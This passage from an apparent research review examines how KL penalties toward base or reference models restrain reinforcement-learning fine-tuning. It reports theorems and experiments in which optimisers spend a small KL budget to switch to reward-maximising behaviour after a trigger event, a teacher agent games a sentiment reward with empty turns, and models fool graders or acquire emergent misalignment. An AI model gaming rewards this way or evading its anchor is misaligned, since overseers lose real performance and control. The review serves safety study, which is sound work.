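K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. U is the utility function, s is a number that encodes the target score, and d is a constant for the code that searches for good actions. The limit does not depend on how the people behave or how long the optimiser acts.

The proof pairs every program with a longer twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts utility-maximising actions. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the twin's starting weight is 2^−Δ times the original's. Data from before E doesn't change this ratio, because the two programs' predictions match until then. Since every program has such a twin, the imitator assigns at least 2^−Δ of its total weight to programs that predict the people will start maximising utility after E. An optimiser that makes this switch therefore incurs a KL penalty of at most Δ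 · ln 2 nats.

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the divergence from the base model would be at most 693 nats, however long the optimiser then acted. For an agent that writes a million tokens, this is less than 0.001 nats per token. For comparison, ordinary training moved some of the small models in Wolf and colleagues' experiment more than 200 nats from their original.

More human data barely helps, because the amount of data does not appear in the limit. It matters only because simple events occur as data accumulates, and those that have not yet occurred take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows with time t more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound, including log t and log log t. For example, the first message dated 2100 is easy to describe, and no amount of data from before that date can contain it. The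 optimiser can imitate people until such an event occurs and use its KL budget afterwards. A frozen base model might be especially vulnerable to this, since developers would keep using it long after its training text ended.

The theorem proves that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, but it doesn't prove that training would find it. Solomonoff induction is also an idealisation that no computer can run, and neural networks can fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained reference policies on small sets of demonstrations for simulated robots. Away from the demonstrations, the networks became more certain instead of less. If the variance of a normally distributed reference policy shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the main term of the KL penalty for a one-unit difference in the average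 action rises from 0.5 to 50 nats.

Such overconfidence would block the optimiser that Cohen and colleagues describe, but it would not make the reference policy a safe anchor, because the penalty would pull the new policy toward whatever the network happened to predict in situations outside its training data. Rudner and colleagues found that this made training slow and unstable, and that using a reference policy that becomes less certain away from its data fixed the problem. That uncertainty helps learning, but an optimiser could also exploit it.

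### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent earned between 0 and 1 points, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. The same base model was also the teacher's reference. The researchers built the agent so that its total KL divergence from this reference over the 256-token conversation could not exceed a set budget, instead of penalizing the divergence.

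With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 points. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more points. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or leave every turn empty, but it still left many empty.

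In both cases the teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so continuing the silence uses almost none of the budget. This resembles the policy in the proof, which uses budget once to switch and then follows a simple pattern.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a behaviour to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

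GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the less optimised teacher as better. It rated the base model better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It also rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of pairs.

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, the average KL per token halved, but the conversations did not become more like the base model's. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. Developers should therefore watch the total KL, especially for agents that run for a long time, because even 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over a million tokens.

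The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem concerns policies that are simple because they maximise reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The researchers also ran only seven agents and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly tight budget can permit behaviour that the imitated people would almost never show.

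### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the anchor rather than the penalty. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of how the people it imitates behave. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns.

Suppose two explanations of an office worker remain plausible:

| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Pessimistic imitator |
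|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Check with a manager | 5% | 29% | 5% |
| Delete the backup | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 25% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 75%, and the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 25% of cases. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two explanations and give some probability to deleting the backup. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion zero probability, so any policy with a finite KL divergence from it never deletes the backup.

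If the true explanation is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. Designers can make it as likely as they wish that the set contains the true explanation by including enough explanations, provided that the true one was among the possibilities from the start.

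Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same explanation. The method also requires people to be available when the imitator asks for help. In theory, the chance of needing help falls toward zero over time, but with no guarantee of how soon. Across AI generations, developers would have to avoid letting an earlier model answer in people's place, because its drift would then become part of the anchor.

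Pessimism also rules out only actions that the imitated people never take. A model that imitates careful, hand-picked demonstrators might exclude deception, but one built from ordinary web text could not, because people often deceive each other in that text. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow moderately superhuman performance but not the best possible, since it would also block useful actions that no person would take.

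### Rewards with heavy tails

The limit of exp(R/β) applies only if the reward has a maximum, and many reward models don't have one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of a reply's true value and an error. They show that training can go wrong, depending on how quickly very large errors become rare.

Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite, so the formula for the optimal model no longer works. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies then exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

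The construction takes the replies that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to 1/t. Since each scores more than t, this adds about one point or more to the average reward. The table compares the KL cost when the reference model's replies score above t with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and with probability exp(−t) (light-tailed).

| Threshold t | New frequency of such replies | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
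|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, each extra point requires less divergence from the base model as the threshold rises, so a policy can gain more points without diverging further overall. With a light tail, the divergence required for an extra point approaches 1 nat.

A policy of this kind behaves almost exactly like the reference model, except that it occasionally produces a reply with an enormous, mistaken score. If true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value is close to the reference model's, so all of the apparent improvement is error. The word "catastrophic" in the title refers to this lack of real improvement. The theorem does not show that the rare replies cause a disaster, or that they are harmless.

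When the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points, but would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model because the sequence is so improbable. Reward models like these do not seem prone to the heavy-tailed failure, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

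But light tails have not prevented over-optimisation in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value, because the features that produce a mistakenly high score may also make a reply worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Developers can avoid heavy tails by limiting the reward. A rule that gives one point for a correct answer and none otherwise has R = 1, so the limit on likelihood ratios applies again. But a cap can introduce its own error. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

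### Similar words, different outcomes

KL divergence does not depend on the stakes of a decision. Suppose an agent that approves payments says "yes" half the time. Making it always say "yes" produces a divergence of 0.69 nats, whether the payment is for lunch or empties the company's account. Translating a long report into another language might produce a divergence of hundreds of nats and change nothing important. A common objection to KL penalties is therefore that they keep a model's sentences natural without restraining its plans.

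This objection is too strong if the penalty covers everything the agent does. The environment responds to the same actions in the same way whichever policy takes them, so the KL divergence between two policies' outcomes can never exceed the total divergence between their actions. But that total can become large over a long task even when every step looks ordinary.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with diabetes. The flawed reward for a policy that gives insulin puts too much weight on the cost of the drug, so the policy learns to give slightly less than the reference policy at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. If each of 1,000 doses added 0.01 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, the total would be 10 nats, enough to make a very unlikely outcome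 routine.

They propose measuring how far two policies diverge in the situations they reach, as well as in the actions they take there. The distribution of these situations and actions is called an occupancy measure. In the diabetes example, it would include how often the patient's blood sugar was at each level, so the penalty would rise as soon as dangerous levels became common.

They combine this with a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

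χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π/π_ref ] − 1

It averages the likelihood ratio itself, where KL averages the ratio's logarithm. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one in the situations the reference policy visits. If all rewards are measured in standard deviations under that policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in flawed reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

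For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the flawed reward rises by 1, then the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the true reward might fall, but by no more than 0.25. The same paper proves that no general guarantee of this kind is possible for almost any penalty on action probabilities alone.

They then trained policies in five simulated settings, using the best coefficient for each penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Units differ between rows.

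| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the blood sugar and pandemic tasks, penalising only the actions left the policy about as good as it was at the start, while penalising occupancy allowed a real improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the reply leads to no further situations. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

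Penalising differences in occupancy would be difficult with an original base model as the anchor. Developers would have to run the old model as an agent to learn which situations it reaches, and it might fail at the first command. If it did, it would reach neither a finished proof nor a disabled security monitor, so the penalty would discourage both. Developers also can't calculate an occupancy measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues used another neural network to estimate the divergence, and its estimates could be wrong for unusual situations.

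### A steeper penalty

The chi-squared divergence can help even without occupancy measures, because it penalizes increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. Raising a one-in-a-million reply to 1% of replies adds only 0.08 nats to KL but about 100 to χ². In the chatbot experiment, the chi-squared penalty gave a slightly higher true reward than KL and varied less between runs, though the difference in reward was smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

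Kwa and colleagues note that their result about heavy tails also applies to KL penalties on visited situations, so changing what developers measure is not enough to avoid the problem. Developers can often avoid it by replacing KL with another divergence, such as chi-squared (χ²). By a standard inequality, a policy can raise the average reward by at most σ · √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. If σ is finite, a cap on χ² limits the gain even from a heavy-tailed reward. In the earlier example with a tail of 1/t³, the chi-squared divergence needed to gain the extra point grows with the threshold, while the KL divergence needed shrinks.

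Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A cap of 1% would let an agent have a 1% chance of doing something the reference policy never does. They prove that under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference policy are those that maximise the flawed utility, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

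A chi-squared penalty would also discourage Mixtral's silent teacher more strongly. Turning a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,026 into a certainty gives a KL penalty of 10 nats but a χ² penalty of about 22,000. The penalty still depends on the probability the imitator assigns to the behaviour. If the imitator assigns a 1% probability to a harmful action that the people it imitates would never take, the χ² penalty is only 99 for making that action certain and less than 1 for raising its probability to 10%.

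## What happens to alignment when training is anchored?

The theoretical limits hold only if training reaches its optimum, so experiments are needed to test whether a KL penalty preserves a real model's behavior. Most of these experiments cover a single round of fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test because a narrow flaw in the training data can make a model harmful on subjects that don't appear in the data.

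### Keeping a narrow flaw narrow

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares five defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. The researchers trained the assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of about 5,400 subtly harmful answers containing insecure code or bad legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the model 24 general questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded its replies.

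The KL defence penalises departures from the original assistant, measured on the same harmful examples. At a coefficient of 0.1, it reduced misaligned replies to the general questions by at least 90% for every dataset. After training on the legal data, for example, the penalty lowered the share of misaligned replies from 25.3% to 2.2%. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it lowered the corresponding rate from 40.8% to 5.8%.

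The table shows how the coefficient affected the 7B model after training on the medical data.

| KL coefficient | Misaligned replies to general questions | Harmful replies to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The last column measures how well the model learned its training data. Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure as a success, because bad medical advice stands in for unusual behaviour a customer might have a good reason to want. At 0.1, the penalty blocked most of the spread of misalignment and about a third of the intended learning. At 0.3 and above, the model was safe mainly because it had learned very little. Each figure comes from a single run.

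Another defence mixed in 5% of ordinary assistant examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. In the 7B model, this reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average and barely affected performance on the narrow task, but it produced incoherent replies more often than the KL penalty did. Penalizing changes in the network's internal activity instead of its outputs had almost no effect.

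### Learning a task that contradicts the reference

The KL penalty did worst when a harmless task required the model to override strongly learned behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with OpSwap, arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. At one difficulty level, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score at this level from 0% to 30%, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0%. The two harder levels gave similar results. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48%, compared with 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

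A complete failure to learn is surprising at a coefficient of 0.1. If the original model gives the new answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the training data always gives that answer, the best compromise between the data and the penalty for a single token would raise that probability to about 97% with the reverse KL, or 91% with the forward KL. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the software scales the data and penalty terms, or from stopping after one pass through the data.

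The KL penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 42% after ordinary fine-tuning and 45% after fine-tuning with the penalty. This is probably because the answers are extracts from the passage, so the original model did not assign high probability to other answers. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a coefficient of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a coefficient of 1.0.

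How much a penalty impedes learning seems to depend more on how confidently the reference model predicts a different answer than on whether the task is new. This matters for an original base model because it would be confidently wrong about many things that later models get right.

### Measuring the penalty on other prompts

Developers can avoid some of this conflict by measuring the penalty on prompts unrelated to the new task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways to use a small set of examples of good behavior while a model learns something else. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and added about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies.

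Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered the model's alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight raised it, but the model learned less of the medical task. The two methods with the best trade-offs between alignment and learning were a KL penalty toward the original model, measured only on the 300 examples, and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned replies. More elaborate methods, such as restricting weight changes to directions considered safe, did worse.

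One possible reason is that a KL penalty gets more information from each example. Ordinary training on a reply uses only the token that came next, whereas a KL penalty compares the model's probabilities with the original model's for every possible next token. A model can memorise 300 replies and still change its general outlook, but it is harder to match the original model's full predictions by memorising.

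In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it, and the user was always right. The model became better at mathematics but also more willing to confirm wrong answers, including some about medicine and capital cities. This time they supplied examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples helped, but the best result came from removing the part of each training step that would have changed the model's behavior on them. Results varied widely across six runs.

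However, only examples about common divisors, not those about capital cities, stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors. In a simpler experiment, the researchers taught a model to assign colours to points using a rule that depended on a trigger word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored little beyond that word, while adding five words helped other categories too. Words about negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they were the most similar to the words with reversed colours.

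A penalty on separate prompts leaves a model free to learn, but it mainly protects behavior on prompts similar to those. Developers who anchored a line of models this way would have to anticipate where behavior might drift, and the areas closest to the new training may be the most vulnerable.

### When one stage has no penalty

Even a penalty that works may suppress broad misalignment only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite an explanation from *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026). A model can fit harmful medical data either by giving bad advice about medicine alone or by becoming harmful in general. The general solution requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty can keep the model at the narrow solution, but Soligo and colleagues found that the misalignment spread after very little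 further training without it.

A line of models passes through many stages of training, including fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and distillation, and customers may fine-tune the finished models too. If each generation has five stages and each stage has a 95% chance of including the penalty, the chance that all fifty stages in ten generations include it is only about 8%. A missed stage would not always do harm, because harm might also require flawed data or a narrow flaw already in the model. But a developer could not assume that a model was safe just because the previous stage had used a penalty. If a missed stage did cause misalignment, a fixed reference would push against it in later stages, while a chained reference would preserve it.

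Other work suggests that a penalty's effect can last after developers remove it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subliminal learning. As in the owl experiments, a teacher with a favourite animal wrote the student's training text, here either number sequences or solutions to mathematics problems. A forward KL penalty tied the student to the original model that both had started from. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then declined steadily to zero.

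The table shows averages across five assistant models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the early KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of naming the animal, number sequences | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Rise in probability of naming the animal, mathematics solutions | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Gain in mathematics accuracy | 23.0 points | 22.2 points |

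The penalty's effect on learning varied between models. Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less in mathematics accuracy with the penalty than without it, while three of the other four models gained more with it.

Applying the penalty only in the first pass also balanced learning and suppressing the trait well, whereas applying it only in the last pass worked poorly. However, Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged trait scores over checkpoints throughout training instead of using only the final model's score. This average favours an early penalty, because a late one cannot lower scores from before it begins. The advantage of early penalties over late ones may therefore be smaller in the final model than it appears.

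These results also differ from those of Feng and colleagues, who found that moderately strengthening the tie to the reference model in DPO made a preference for owls spread more. Yanagisawa and colleagues varied a constant penalty from 0.0001 to 10 and found that a stronger penalty reduced the animal trait. As they weakened the penalty from its highest setting, mathematics accuracy recovered before the trait became strong. The two groups used different training methods, data and forms of KL, so a developer would have to test how a penalty affects hidden traits in each new setting.

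*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that neither good nor bad behavior can be assumed to last. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this recovery depended on differences in reply length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. A single test after one stage of training may therefore reveal little about how a model will behave after the next.

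### Does distance predict what a model loses?

If conduct fades as a model moves away from its reference, developers could use KL divergence as a warning sign even if they don't penalise it in training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the main evidence, from a study of how models lose old skills. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from a small image-recognition network. The network first learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Its KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the digits, closely predicted how much it forgot about clothes.

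The relationship was weaker for language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting with standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy.

In the small network, the forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better than the reverse KL, which had an R² of 0.93. Changes in the weights were much poorer predictors, and even a measure that emphasized the parameters important for the earlier task had an R² of only 0.58. This favours constraining the model's outputs over elastic weight consolidation, the alternative that Pope suggested studying.

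Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. It trains on replies the model already produces, so it tends to find a nearby solution. For example, suppose a model solves 20% of problems. If it drops its wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, it gets a perfect score at a reverse KL of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, from the original. No model with a perfect score can be closer. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect-scoring model that the network can represent.

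Fine-tuning a model on answers it didn't write can move it much further from where it started for the same score. Across generations, a penalty for moving away from the original base model may therefore be most useful when a new model learns from another system's text. But the source of the text matters more than the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on answers from one that had already gone through reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model forgot no more than the model that wrote the answers.

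Some evidence suggests that how far training moves a model matters for its dispositions as well as its skills. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models with the assistants they were made from. The models with the largest KL divergence tended to lose the most on tests of trustworthiness. This is only a correlation, and training that moves a model further may also differ in other ways.

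*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) directly changed how far models moved from a reference model by adding a KL penalty while fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics and programming. A larger penalty coefficient generally reduced both beneficial and harmful changes in the models' alignment.

### Resisting a flawed reward

Some alternatives to KL penalties use no anchor. Ackermann and colleagues, whose formula for reference resets describes how a chain drifts, compared such resets with a fixed reference and with gradient regularization. Gradient regularization penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes as the weights change. They argue that a flawed reward often has narrow peaks, where a small change in a reply produces a large, undeserved rise in score. Gradient regularization steers training toward flatter regions, where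 the reward is more likely to be accurate.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The instruction-following scores are the share of replies that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference replies. The mathematics scores are true accuracy after training in which a small language model graded the answers.

| Test and model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
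|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the models learned to fool the grader in the mathematics test. For example, the smaller model filled its answers with extra brackets and formatting tags. The KL penalty did better than unregularized training in every comparison, but gradient regularization did better than both.

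In a separate test on summarising Reddit posts, resetting the reference also worked better than keeping it fixed for three of the four models. With Pythia 1B, resets raised the share of summaries judged better than the reference summary from 62% to 78%. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference while gradually lowering β, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resetting.

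These results weaken the case for using a fixed reference to get the best performance from a flawed reward in one run. They are weaker evidence about drift across generations, because the tests scored reply quality and did not check whether the model's other dispositions had changed. Gradient regularization also does nothing to keep a model near an earlier one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. A reward that scores confident wording slightly higher everywhere might have no sharp peak to avoid, yet it could push every generation toward such wording. Developers could combine gradient regularization with a fixed anchor, but the experiments used it only as a replacement for the KL penalty.

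### From an aligned assistant to a raw base model

In most of these experiments, the reference model was an assistant that already behaved well. Ackermann and colleagues sometimes used models that had only learned a task from examples, but none of the language-model experiments used a raw base model as the reference or followed several generations of models.

A KL penalty tends to preserve the behaviour of its reference model, and this should also hold when the reference is a base model, because it follows from the objective. The reduction in harmful behaviour may not carry over. Kaczér and colleagues note that emergent misalignment may be partly due to a model forgetting what it learned in post-training. A base model never had that training, so penalizing divergence from it could not restore what the assistant had forgotten. It could even speed up the forgetting by rewarding the new model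 for returning to its earlier behaviour. For conduct, the experiments therefore add to the case for using an early assistant as the reference.

A distant reference would also change how training begins. In these experiments, the new model usually started as a copy of its reference, so the penalty started at zero and grew as the model changed. A model several generations removed from the original would start with a large penalty, which would push it back toward the old model from the first step, even if the new data contained nothing harmful. The coefficients that worked in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a distant reference would need.

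The effect over several generations depends partly on the small amount of misalignment that a penalty fails to prevent. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, the assistant gave misaligned replies to 0.08% of general questions before training and 1.6% after penalised training on the medical data. This is a roughly twentyfold increase, though such a low starting rate is hard to measure precisely. In a chain, if equally flawed data multiplied the odds by the same factor again, the second generation would give misaligned replies about 24% of the time. With a fixed reference, the rate would stay near 1.6% if each generation reached the same optimum.

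That calculation extends a single round of training to two, and real models may not follow it. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, but their penalty was too weak to show what a strong one would do. Developers could test this directly by repeating the medical experiment over several generations, with some lines of models regularized toward the original assistant, some toward their latest predecessor, and some toward the raw base model.

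## How much capability does a fixed anchor cost?

A fixed anchor penalises improvements as well as drift, so the capability lost depends on how far a model has to move from the anchor to gain a skill. A short calculation gives the minimum distance.

### The least a new skill can cost

Suppose the frozen base model completes a task with probability p, and developers want the new model to complete it with probability q. Every reply either succeeds or fails. The KL divergence between the two models then splits into a part for the change in the success rate, a part for changes among the successful replies, and a part for changes among the failures. The parts within each group can't be negative, and they are zero if the new model keeps the old relative odds there. Therefore

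KL(π_new ‖ π_base) ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

If the base model succeeds one time in a million and the new model has to succeed 90% of the time, the new model's KL divergence from the base model must be at least 0.9 × ln(900,000) + 0.1 × ln(0.1), or about 12.1 nats. This minimum applies to every training method because it depends only on the two models' success rates.

The table gives the minimum for other tasks. The last column is the largest KL coefficient at which training to the optimum reaches 90% success, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

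| Base model's success rate | Minimum KL to reach 90% (nats) | Largest β that reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.11 |
| 1 in a million | 12.1 | 0.062 |
| 1 in a billion | 18.3 | 0.044 |

A task at which the base model succeeds a thousand times less often requires only about 6 nats more divergence from the base model. But a coefficient low enough for the model to learn a rare skill also allows it to learn equally rare faults. At β = 0.062, training multiplies the odds of success by about nine million, and it does the same to the odds of any bad habit that the reward mistakenly scores one point too high.

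A KL budget has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues' simulated teacher learned to leave its turns empty under budgets of 10 and 20 nats. A developer who allowed the 12.1 nats needed for one such skill would also have allowed the 10-nat agent's empty turns.

A small average divergence can hide a large divergence on a few prompts. If only 1% of training prompts require the skill, it adds only 0.12 nats to the average. But on those prompts the new model still has to diverge by the full 12.1 nats, and the reward there has to outweigh the resulting penalty.

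Longer tasks can require more KL divergence from the base model because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose an agent needs 100 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of finishing is less than one in 10³⁰, and raising that to 90% takes at least 62 nats. A task of 200 such steps takes 124. If the base model were right 99% of the time at each step, it would already finish 37% of the 100-step tasks, and reaching 90% would take only 0.6 nats. The divergence required therefore depends on how reliable the base model is at each step as well as how long the task is.

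An agent could also use all of such a budget on a single step. With 62 nats, it could take with certainty an action to which the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷.

### Why the penalty has to be weak

The minimum applies to the closest model that has the skill, but training may never find that model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a penalty toward the base model affects that search.

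Their starting point is coverage, which they measure by how many replies one would have to sample, on average, to see a best-scoring one:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(best replies | x)

A lower C means better coverage. If a model gives a best reply 50% of the time on half its prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, then C = (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

Coverage determines how well a developer can do without any training. A developer who samples N replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward will miss a best reply at most C/N of the time, so 5,100 samples per prompt would bring the failure rate in this example to 1% or less. Huang and colleagues ask which training methods also need only moderately more samples and training steps as the base model's C grows.

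A strong penalty for departing from the base model rules out near-best results. Suppose the best reply earns 1 point and a common, slightly worse reply earns 0.98. With a penalty strength of β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds of giving the best reply rather than the other by exp(0.04), or 1.04, which barely changes them. At β = 0.005, it multiplies them by about 55. In general, developers who want to halve the shortfall in reward have to roughly halve β.

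With a weak penalty, a model can come close to the best reward, but training can also go wrong on the way there. For example, a prompt might have one best reply, which earns 1 point and has a probability of 10%, one decent reply, which earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%, and many rare, worthless replies that share the remaining 40%. The average reward is 0.55. REINFORCE, the basic method from which most reinforcement learning for language models derives, changes each reply's internal score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. The decent reply's score therefore rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, and the best reply's in proportion to 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The decent reply gains so much more that the best reply's probability falls, even though the average reward rises.

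Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can become extreme. They construct a problem with a single prompt on which the base model gives the best reply at least one time in six, so a developer could find that reply by sampling the base model a few times. Before REINFORCE settles within a small shortfall ε of the best possible reward, the probability of the best reply drops to roughly exp(−c/√ε), where c is a constant. Training then takes exponentially many steps to bring it back.

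The result holds for every strength of KL penalty toward the base model, and it assumes perfect gradients, so gradient noise doesn't cause it. It arises partly because reverse KL barely penalises dropping replies. Dropping a reply that the base model gives a sixth of the time adds only ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats, to the KL, which at β = 0.01 is a penalty of less than 0.002 points of reward. By the time the penalty is large enough to have a noticeable effect, the model has lost most of the coverage.

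### How moving the reference helps

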